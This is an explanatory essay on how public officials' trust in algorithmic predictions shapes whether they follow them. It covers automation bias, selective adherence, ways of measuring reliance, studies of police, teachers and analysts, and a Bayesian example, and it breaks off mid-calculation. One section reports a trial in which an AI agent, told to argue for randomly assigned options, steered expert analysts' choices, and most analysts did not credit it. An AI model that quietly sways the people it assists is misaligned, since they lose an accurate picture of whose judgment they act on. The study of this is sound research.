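# How Trust in an Algorithm's Prediction Shapes Whether Officials Follow It

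## Officials who decide with a model's prediction in front of them

Police officers, judges, caseworkers and other public officials often see a computer model's prediction before they decide what to do. The model estimates something the official cannot yet know, such as where a suspect is heading or whether a defendant will offend again. How much the prediction matters depends on whether the official believes it and acts on it. Psychologists and scholars of public administration have offered competing accounts of when officials do. One is that officials defer to the model too readily, and another is that they follow it mainly when it agrees with their own judgment.

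Suppose two people rob a cash machine and drive off west in a fast car. A dispatcher asks a patrol officer to help close off the area, and she can either wait beside the motorway entrance or block a road into the neighbouring town. Officers who know this kind of robbery expect the motorway, and so does she. The system on her screen recommends the road into town, and she can't check whether the recommendation is right before she has to move. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used this scenario in an experiment with Dutch police and modelled the system on one that the Dutch police were developing.

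### What the model supplies and what the official decides

Models of this kind mostly learn from past records. They estimate what is likely in a new case from groups of earlier cases that share its features. Some criminal courts receive risk scores, and predictive policing systems produce "heat maps" of predicted crime. A benefits office may see a flag on a claim that looks fraudulent, and an agency with too few places may get a ranking of applicants. These are all estimates, whereas a recommendation also proposes an action, as when a policing system selects a road for an officer. Recommending an action involves a policy choice, because a risk score of seven out of ten doesn't determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

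When the stakes are high, agencies more often use a model's output to advise a person than let it take effect on its own, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) observe in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. An arrangement in which a person must decide or approve first is usually called a "human in the loop". The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American government.

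Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons policymakers might want a person involved in a decision, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they mean. Several concern the quality of the decision, since a person might spot a mistake or take over when the system breaks down. Others would hold even if the person did not improve the decision. A judge can give a defendant reasons for a sentence, and some people think it is an affront to dignity for a machine to judge a human being, however accurately. Somebody also has to answer for the decision, and it may be an official who had no real power to change it, a role for which Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge".

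These officials usually had a good deal of freedom, or discretion, before they had a model's predictions. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* grouped together schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies because their workers deal directly with the public and have wide say over who gets a benefit or a penalty. Front-line workers need discretion because general rules never quite fit the case at hand. A rule that patrols must cover likely escape routes, for example, can't account for roadworks that began that morning. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) presents the traditional defence of discretion as one in which official policy sets a default and front-line workers depart from it when their professional judgment identifies a case where doing so would do real good.

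Officials' discretion also leaves room for haste and prejudice. A caseworker with too many files sorts people into types to save time, and some of those types will be unfair. This is why some observers see a predictive model as a threat to discretion, while others see it as a remedy for haste and prejudice. Officials often keep their discretion when a model is introduced, at least formally. Crootof and colleagues quote the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*, which described COMPAS, a risk assessment used in sentencing, as merely one tool and left judges free to rely on some parts of it and reject others.

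### Trust, following and four ways of going wrong

*Trust* is the officer's belief that the system's output is sound enough to act on. Here, she thinks the software's prediction of the robbers' route is probably right. Lee and See define trust more generally in *Trust in automation* as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

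*Following*, also called adherence, means doing what the system recommends, whatever the reason. If it recommends the road into town and she goes there, she has followed it. If she goes to the motorway instead, that is an *override*. *Reliance* is narrower than following. She relies on the system only if its output changes what she would otherwise have done, for example if she would have gone to the motorway but goes into town because of the recommendation.

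Many authors use "reliance" both for following advice and for being influenced by it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for instance, uses the word for whether people act on advice, and contrasts it with trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. This looser usage is misleading when the system recommends the motorway to an officer who was going there anyway, because she follows the recommendation without being influenced by it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that counting how often people agree with a system doesn't show how its advice influenced them. Following a recommendation is also poor evidence of trust, since an officer with serious doubts about the software may still go where it recommends because her sergeant expects her to.

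*Automation bias* means following an automated output despite other evidence that it is wrong. An officer shows it if she follows a prediction that a car is heading into town even though a colleague has just radioed that he saw it on the motorway slip road. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a strong form, in which the person knows about the contrary evidence, from a weak form, in which she doesn't check evidence that is easily available. The officer would show the weak form if she had her radio turned down. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, count public administration among the fields where the problem has become serious. But the classic evidence comes from other fields, mostly aviation and health care, and a pilot with a highly reliable autopilot is in a rather different position from a police officer with new software.

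*Algorithm aversion* means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. The officer shows it if she would have gone to the town road on a colleague's tip but ignores the same tip because software produced it. If she would have ignored her colleague too, she is confident in her own judgment rather than averse to algorithms.

*Confirmation bias* is a tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence so that it favours what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that people usually do this unwittingly. They often notice evidence against their belief but look for a way to discredit it or explain it away. So the officer accepts a prediction of the motorway at a glance, but when the system predicts the town, she starts to question how old its data are. She thinks she is being careful, whereas a defence lawyer does something similar on purpose.

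*Selective adherence* is a pattern in which officials follow advice more often when it fits what they already believe, particularly a stereotype about the person they are judging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term for the case of stereotypes. The officer shows it if she acts on predictions that the robbers will flee to an immigrant neighbourhood but dismisses equally good predictions that they will flee to a wealthy suburb. An officer who favours the motorway because she has worked on twenty such robberies is not stereotyping anyone. The two officers can look much the same to an observer, however, since both act on predictions they agree with and dismiss the rest.

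Researchers call advice *congruent* when it matches the decision-maker's own prior judgment and *incongruent* when it contradicts it. Only incongruent advice lets an observer tell automation bias from confirmation bias. If an officer already favours the motorway and the system recommends it too, either bias leads the officer there. If the system recommends the town instead, an officer prone to automation bias drives into town, while one prone to confirmation bias stays with the motorway.

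### Two hopes for the person in charge

One hope is that people will catch the model's errors, and there is some basis for it. Models can fail badly when a case differs even slightly from those they learned from, and they use stand-ins for what the agency cares about. A person can notice what the data leave out. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be fine for most patients but quite wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for that. People might also correct bias. Facial recognition has made more mistakes with Black women than with white men, which is one reason a legislator might want an officer to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

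Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud, in some cases without any human review. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not reply. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The audit is only limited evidence that human review reduces errors, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. Even with review, a 44% error rate is disastrous when the findings are accusations of fraud.

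It is also odd to ask people to supervise a system that an agency bought because it was supposed to judge better than they do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that oversight policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, an assumption nobody has properly examined.

The other hope is that a fair model will correct people's prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this the "promise of neutrality" and describe it as an important reason why police forces and courts adopted predictive systems. Supporters in the United States presented predictive policing as an answer to racially discriminatory policing. The case for these systems starts with human inconsistency. Two judges may treat the same facts differently, and one judge may treat them differently on different days, whereas a finished model gives the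 same output for the same inputs. A consistent model can still be unfair, because it can learn discrimination from past records and repeat it. But if an agency's model is fair, the hope is that officials will decide more fairly with it than without it.

To catch the model's errors and also lose her own prejudices, an official must override the model when it is wrong and defer to it when she is wrong. She therefore needs to know which situation she is in. This is roughly what Raees and Papangelis mean by "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An official who always defers catches none of the model's errors, though a fair model would at least correct her prejudices. She could avoid the model's mistakes by ignoring every prediction, but she would then keep her prejudices.

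Following predictions selectively undermines both accuracy and equal treatment. Suppose a caseworker must decide which of forty families to investigate, twenty from a group she distrusts and twenty from a group she does not. The model marks ten families in each group as high risk and is right about all forty. She follows every prediction that fits her expectations and overrides half of those that contradict them. In the distrusted group, she investigates the ten high-risk families and five of the low-risk ones. In the other group, she investigates only five of the ten high-risk families. She therefore investigates three times as many families in the distrusted group, although the model marked the same number in each. She still followed the model in thirty of the forty cases, and that overall rate would look acceptable in an annual report.

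If the model wrongly marks some families in the distrusted group as dangerous, she accepts all of those errors because they match what she already expected. She catches half of the same errors about the other group, so her review mostly protects families she was already inclined to trust.

In a more extreme case, she follows the model whenever its prediction matches her own judgment and overrides it whenever it doesn't. If she has only two options, she then makes the same decisions she would have made without the model, but its predictions may change how those decisions look to her and to others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a prediction in line with an official's prejudice can serve as a mathematical endorsement of it, and that officials may feel less responsible for a decision when a machine seems to be in charge. If they are right, an official who was hesitating over a prejudiced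 decision could become more willing to make it when a score supports it, while an opposing score would do little to stop her. Testing the model for bias before deployment would not reveal this, because the disparity arises only when she chooses which predictions to accept.

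## How trust turns into following, and how both are measured

Several studies have found people who say they distrust a model but follow its recommendations, along with a few who praise a model but ignore it. Part of this mismatch between stated trust and behavior is real, and part comes from how researchers measure the two.

### Asking people whether they trust a model

Trust questionnaires usually ask people how much they agree with statements about a system, on a numbered scale. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked Greek teachers how much they agreed with statements about whoever had marked a piece of schoolwork, from −5 (completely disagree) to +5 (completely agree). The statements covered the marker's ability, good intent, fairness and responsibility, and whether the teacher could understand the reasoning behind the mark. The Dutch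 police experiment with the fleeing robbers also used a trust questionnaire, and recorded which road the officers chose.

People's answers about trust depend a lot on what the question is about and when it is asked. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 369 American judges in which 65% agreed that AI is a useful tool against bias but should never completely replace a judge's discretion. It is hard to predict from that result what any of them would do with a particular risk score. Timing matters because someone who has just accepted a model's answer may rate the model more highly to justify that choice. The paper also cites earlier research that found surprisingly little correlation between people's ratings of computer systems and their willingness to use them.

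### Measuring what the advice changed

Behaviour is easier to observe than trust, though not much easier to interpret. When the decision is a number, such as the chance that a defendant will commit another crime, researchers often ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask again. From the answers they calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

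Suppose a probation officer first puts a defendant's risk at 30%, then sees the model's estimate of 60% and settles on 40%. She has moved 10 of the 30 points between her first estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is one third. It would be zero if she had ignored the model and one if she had adopted its estimate.

The formula gives no value when an officer's first estimate equals the advice, because the officer then has no distance to move. When the two are very close, it exaggerates small changes. An officer who goes from 58% to 60% to match the model gets a weight of one for a two-point change. Kennedy and colleagues use a version that ignores whether the officer moved toward the advice or away from it. If the model predicted 60%, an officer who dropped from 30% to 20% would get a weight of one third, the same as one who rose from 30% to 40%.

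Some studies instead report the distance between the final estimate and the advice. This is simpler, but it makes people who started close to the advice look influenced. Someone who began at 58% and ignored the model's advice of 60% finishes two points away from that advice, while the officer who moved from 30% to 40% is still twenty points away.

### Agreement is not influence

When the decision is a choice between two roads, there is no distance to measure, so the nearest equivalent is to count how often people switch. Suppose the patrol officer notes her own choice of road on 100 robbery calls before she looks at the screen. The system recommends the same road in 70 calls, and she takes it in 68 of them. (In the other two she changes her mind for some other reason, perhaps a late radio message.) The system recommends the other road in the remaining 30 calls, and she switches to it in 9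 of them.

She has followed the system in 77 of the 100 calls, but her own choices already matched 70 of the recommendations before she saw them. Where she and the system disagreed, she switched to its recommendation only 30% of the time. Her chief might overestimate her trust in the software by looking only at the 77.

A colleague of hers knows less about robberies. The system agrees with him in 40 calls, and he follows it in all of them. It contradicts him in 60, and he switches in 30. He follows the system 70% of the time, less often than she does, but he changes his mind in half of the cases where it contradicts him. Ranking the two officers by how often they follow the system would wrongly suggest that she relies on it more.

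This is why *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) measures reliance only in cases where the first decision differs from the advice. A police force that stores only the recommendation and the final decision can calculate the 77% but not the 30%.

A switch can happen for reasons other than the system's advice. The officer abandoned her own choice in 2 of the 70 calls where the system agreed with her, and at that rate about one of her nine switches would have happened anyway. Counting switches also misses any effect on her confidence, which may rise when the system agrees with her even though she drives to the same place. Experimenters can account for switches that would have happened anyway by choosing the advice at random and comparing people who received different advice. They then don't need to ask for a first view, which is useful because people may cling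 to an answer once they have written it down.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The number of times an officer changes her decision after seeing the model's advice doesn't show whether she was right to change it. *Over-reliance* means giving up a correct decision to follow the model's wrong advice, while *under-reliance* means keeping a wrong decision when the model's advice is correct. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both.

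Suppose we later learn which road the robbers took in each of the officer's 30 disagreements with the system. The system was right in 20 of them, and she was right in the other 10.

| | She switches | She keeps her own choice |
|---|---|---|
| System right, officer wrong (20 calls) | 6 (correct) | 14 (under-reliance) |
| System wrong, officer right (10 calls) | 3 (over-reliance) | 7 (correct) |

She ends up on the right road 13 times, compared with 10 if she had no system and 20 if she always deferred to it. The system helps her a little, but she switches to its recommendation in 30% of the calls where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, so she isn't telling good recommendations from bad ones. She gains only because the system is right more often than she is when they disagree.

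Professionals can rely on a model too little to benefit from it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and found no improvement in their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. If a doctor and a model both look at the same image, the same shadow may mislead them both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

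### Police and lawyers who weigh an algorithm's advice

Much of the older research tested the simpler question of whether people take advice from an algorithm as readily as from a person. Studies of algorithm aversion go back at least to Robyn Dawes in 1979, and Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues revived the subject in 2015. Jennifer Logg and others then questioned whether the aversion exists, and the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, became known as *algorithm appreciation*. Kennedy and colleagues review this literature and find that its conclusions still diverge. Part of the reason is that when an experiment compares a person's own estimate with an algorithm's, researchers can mistake ordinary self-confidence for a dislike of machines.

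Kennedy and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people the same advice from different sources. They surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law in October and November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. About 29% had worked in law enforcement and 42% were lawyers or law students, but fewer than 3% were judges.

In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to a survey of 286 people like the respondent, to a judge with more than ten years' experience, or to an algorithm built from thousands of past cases.

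Most respondents (79%) gave the advice a weight below one half, staying closer to their own view. Respondents gave the judge's advice about 12% more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's about 6% more than the judge's. On the cruder measure of distance from the advice, the algorithm's lead over the judge was only about one point, which could easily be chance. An earlier experiment on a national sample found about the same 6% preference for the algorithm over the judge, so professional experience does not seem to have made these respondents more averse to algorithms. But they may have been responding to the mention of thousands of past cases rather than to the advice coming from a machine.

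Respondents' comments often didn't fit their behaviour. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that algorithms are good but gave this one no weight. These are a few cases picked from a large sample. As a group, respondents wrote slightly more favourably about the algorithm than about the judge or the survey, and they also gave it slightly more weight, so trust and behaviour were consistent on average. The mismatch is clearer in their comments on the general trend towards using algorithms for bail and sentencing, where negative comments outnumbered positive ones.

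In the other two experiments, respondents made a single decision without giving an initial estimate. In one, they imagined being a judge deciding whether to let police search a robbery suspect's home. The identification was always 75% certain, but it came from an anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher when the identification came from the program than when it came from the informant, and almost the same as when it came from the eyewitness. Some respondents who worried that the software might be racially biased still said they would probably issue the warrant.

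The last experiment concerned a prison sentence for a cocaine offence. Guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended only 2. Respondents stayed closer to the 2-year recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from an algorithm or an experienced judge. They may trust an algorithm to estimate risk but not to set a punishment. Kennedy and colleagues also suggest that a request for leniency is more persuasive from a prosecutor, who normally wants a harsher sentence. Since respondents treated the judge's advice much like the algorithm's, the result is weak evidence that people are averse to machines in particular.

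### Teachers who accepted harsh marks from an AI

The experiment on Greek teachers comes closer to the job of a human in the loop, because the advice was plainly wrong. Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the proposal too harsh, while the others saw only one, which made the fair mark 2 and the proposal too lenient. Half the teachers in each group learned that the proposed mark came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave the mark he or she thought the work deserved.

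The researchers call the distance between this final mark and the fair one the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points. Teachers left more of the harsh error uncorrected when they thought a machine had made it. The average gap was 1.59 points when the harsh mark came from the AI and 1.39 when it came from a colleague, a difference of about 14%. The headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for where teachers worked and what they taught, where the difference was 0.30 points.

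With the lenient mark, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels. Their estimate was slightly in the other direction, but the margin of error ran from about −0.64 to +0.41 points, which includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark. So the experiment doesn't establish that teachers treat lenient marks from the two sources alike. A separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

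The teachers rated the AI well below a human colleague for trust, by around two points on some of the scales when the mark was lenient. Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but the teachers' average willingness to let it grade was about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. One asked whether an AI could take into account a student's absence through illness. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that distrust hadn't made the teachers more vigilant. The headline of Monash University's press release about the same experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is wrong because the teachers trusted the AI less, even though they followed it more when it was harsh.

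Among teachers who saw the same kind of mark, those who thought more highly of the marker's ability tended to correct the mark less. Trust can therefore help explain which teachers defer, even though it doesn't explain why teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's.

Goulas and colleagues offer an explanation based on trust. They argue that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent, and they attribute over half of the effect to the AI's higher perceived ability and responsibility. But they also report that teachers rated the human marker as more able in both the harsh and the lenient case, and that harshness only narrowed the gap. These claims are hard to reconcile. The teachers gave their ratings after marking the work, so the marking may have influenced the ratings.

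The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash University presents these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, but the paper makes a weaker claim because the margins of error overlap for some comparisons. The experiment was also unusually easy in one respect, because teachers could work out the fair mark from the labels on the page. A real exam script leaves more room for doubt, which might lead teachers to rely on the AI more or to think harder for themselves.

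### Deferring without a firm view

Teachers who could count the correct answers had a solid basis for disagreeing with the AI. Officials often have less to go on, and sometimes no view at all until the model supplies one. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of something close to this situation, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

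The 50 participants were professional analysts who specialise in working out causes from data. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice service for farmers. The task included four choices, each with two defensible answers. Two of the choices listed in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) were whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more. For each choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that answer, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

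Analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so some of that is agreement rather than influence, but the random design lets us separate the two. If analysts match the agent 86% of the time whichever answer it favours, they choose a given answer in 86% of cases when the agent favours it and in 14% when it favours the alternative. Herdağdelen and colleagues report this difference of 72 percentage points as the effect. Assuming that nobody picked an answer just to defy the agent, the random assignment determined about 72% of the choices.

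Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and the trial was too small to rule out chance. But the earlier choices still mattered to the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned leanings alone predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Many analysts probably had no position to defend when the agent gave its opinion. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side were only slightly harder to sway. When the agent contradicted them, 60% switched, 53 points more than when it agreed with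 them. That effect is still very large, though smaller than the 72-point one, as one would expect if a prior view offers some protection. The comparison is loose because analysts chose when to commit to a side, and those who did so early may have differed from the rest.

The first opinion in a discussion tends to pull later ones towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. KIberblick suggests that the agent benefited from it. A human colleague who spoke first and argued well might have had similar success. The trial compared agents that leaned in different directions, so it can't show whether the analysts would have deferred less to a person.

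Nor can it show that they relied on the agent too much. Over-reliance requires a wrong answer, as Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, and both options were defensible. The agent was also useful in other ways. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. An analyst can reasonably accept a competent assistant's choice between two sound methods. The danger is that many analysts will make the same choice without noticing. According to KIberblick, an agent with no instructions to favour anything picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

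The analysts' own accounts showed little of this influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This is a problem for agencies that plan to check officials' independence by asking them to explain their decisions.

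The trial exaggerates ordinary conditions in some respects. Its designers told the agent to argue for one side, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Still, IT之家 reports that neither greater experience nor lower trust in AI reliably protected the analysts.

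Expertise appears to help more when an answer can be clearly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work. The sample is small, but the contrast with the Anthropic trial makes sense because an expert can catch an invalid calculation, whereas there is no error to catch when both methods are sound.

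The studies fit the idea that people defer more when they have no firm view of their own. The police and legal professionals wrote down an estimate first, and most then gave the advice less than half the weight. The analysts usually heard the agent's opinion before forming their own, and mostly adopted it. But the police and legal professionals received only a single number, while the analysts received an hour of reasoned help, so the lack of a prior view may explain only part of the difference. A caseworker who sees the risk score first when opening a new file is more like the analysts in this respect, while a patrol officer who already expects the robbers to be on the motorway is more like the police and legal professionals.

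## Why a prediction that agrees is trusted more

An official who already has a view tends to trust a model's prediction more when it matches that view. Psychologists have mostly treated this as a bias. Economists have pointed out that a reasonable person would often do the same, since someone who is usually right has grounds to doubt a source that contradicts her. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A biased official will resist good advice even when she knows how good it is, but one who reasons well and overrates her own accuracy may only need to see how often she has been right.

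### Wishes, scrutiny and distance

*Motivated reasoning* means interpreting evidence in favour of a conclusion one wants to be true. A detective who has spent three weeks building a case against a suspect wants him to be guilty, so she may be quick to accept a high risk score. But she also expects him to be guilty, perhaps for good reasons, and it is hard to tell from her reaction whether she accepts the score because of what she wants or what she expects.

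In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) separated the two. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime and refugees. Participants first gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above or below their figure. The message came either from a source that sent only true messages or from one that sent only false ones, and participants estimated how likely it was to be true. Since they considered "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message helped them identify its source. Yet they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their political party than when it went against it. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and again when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later.

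Nine points is a modest effect, and it was measured on topics that divide Americans politically. A patrol officer has no political stake in which road the robbers took, but the wish to have been right may be enough to cause a similar distortion. Thaler found one when the messages concerned participants' own performance in the experiment.

Another explanation is that people scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely. In a 1979 experiment reviewed in *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999), Lord, Ross and Lepper asked 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it to assess research on whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept supportive evidence at face value and look hard for flaws in opposing evidence. However, the two groups might have read the research differently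 for reasons other than their beliefs about capital punishment.

A 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross is more convincing because the researchers created the first impressions themselves. They showed 70 undergraduates a video of a nine-year-old girl playing in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Half of each group then estimated her reading level, which averaged 4.29 school grades for the well-off setting and 3.90 for the poor one. The other half first watched a second video, the same for everyone, in which she answered some questions well and others badly. Their estimates averaged 4.67 and 3.71, so seeing the same extra evidence more than doubled the gap.

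Something similar seems to happen with advice from a model. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes experiments in which people gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion and its explanation. They often paid little attention to the explanation's content, especially when the suggestion matched their opinion. This is partly reasonable, because when two sources disagree at least one must be wrong, so a busy official should probably spend her time on disagreements. But she is biased if she then looks for mistakes in the model's prediction without also checking her own judgment.

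When the advice is a number, the size of the disagreement matters too. A probation officer who puts a defendant's risk at 30% will probably give more weight to a model's estimate of 40% than to one of 90%. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice more the further it was from their own first judgment. One explanation is *naive realism*, the tendency to think that one sees the world as it is and that anyone who disagrees must therefore be ill-informed or biased.

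There are exceptions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* also mentions clinicians who moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strongly disagreeing at first. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose among AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. Their most common choice (40%) was an adviser that appealed to values they shared but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. People may enjoy hearing the other side when they are only choosing whom to consult. The preference weakened when participants considered letting an adviser draft messages or act for them.

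### Agreement as a sign of quality

People who believe their own judgment is accurate can judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this with advisers who differed in accuracy and in how often they agreed with the participant. Participants who never learned the right answers placed more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on that trust. Accuracy mattered more to participants who did learn the answers.

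Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, extended the idea to predictive models. They asked 301 people recruited online to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. On each of the first 20 cases, most people felt sure and gave the same answer. The researchers set the model to match that answer in 40%, 70% or all of the 20 cases, but kept it right 70% of the time in every version.

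All three versions then made identical predictions on ten harder cases. Participants who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least. They also thought the model was more accurate and more competent, although it wasn't. The extra agreement led them to follow the model more even when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Participants relied more on the model when its score was higher, and its earlier agreement with them had no clear effect on how much they relied on it. It seems that people use agreement as a substitute for information about accuracy and largely stop using it once they have that information. This counts against an explanation based on motivated reasoning, because someone who resents being contradicted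 should still resent it after seeing the model's score. However, among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those it had agreed with more often still rated it more competent and reliable.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) later found a weaker effect in a task closer to the work of a court. Its 493 participants predicted whether real defendants from Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. For each participant, the algorithm agreed with their own answer on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The number of matches made little difference to how much participants relied on the algorithm afterwards. Among those who did not learn the outcomes, participants with five matches relied on it somewhat more than those with one, but nine matches did not increase reliance further. Agreement also made participants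 more confident in their own predictions, but only when they did not learn the outcomes.

Two features of the design may explain the difference. Participants knew from the start that the algorithm was well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the defendants it gave a 70% risk were arrested again. They therefore had less need to judge it by whether it agreed with them. The researchers also varied agreement only on hard cases, where participants' first answers were right just 45% of the time, so agreement with those answers was weak evidence that the algorithm was accurate.

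The rise in confidence is more worrying. When someone knows that a model is good, its agreement gives her some reason to be more confident in her own ability. But these participants did no better than chance on the cases in question, and the researchers had arranged the agreement by switching between two algorithms. An official in that position would learn to trust herself more without becoming more accurate.

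### When it is reasonable to doubt a model that disagrees

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that agreement is evidence of quality. A reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is, and who follows Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence), will think better of the newspaper when its reports match her expectations. This doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking, because if her expectations are usually right, a good newspaper will match them more often than a bad one.

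The same reasoning applies to the patrol officer. Suppose she is 80% sure that the robbers took the motorway, and that she is right in 80 out of 100 such calls. She thinks the new system on her screen is equally likely to be good, picking the correct road 90% of the time, or useless, picking it 50% of the time. Its mistakes are independent of hers.

A good system recommends the motorway when the robbers are there and it is right, or when they are heading into town and it is wrong:

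0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A useless system recommends the motorway half the time. So if the recommendation is the motorway, the chance that the system is good rises from 50% to about 60%:

0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

If the recommendation is the town, the chance that the system is good falls to about 34%:

0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

She still has to choose a road. As far as she knows, the system has a 70% chance of being right, halfway between 90% and 50%. If it recommends the town, her confidence in the motorway should become:

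(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The officer should still drive to the motorway, though with less confidence than before. If the system had recommended the motorway, her confidence would have risen to about 90%. She has made no mistake, and she would be right less often if she switched to the system's recommendation. To an observer, though, her behaviour would look like confirmation bias, because she follows the system only when it agrees with her and trusts it less after it disagrees.

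Now suppose that she still feels 80% sure but is right in only 60 out of 100 such calls. When the system recommends the town, the correct calculation is:

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39

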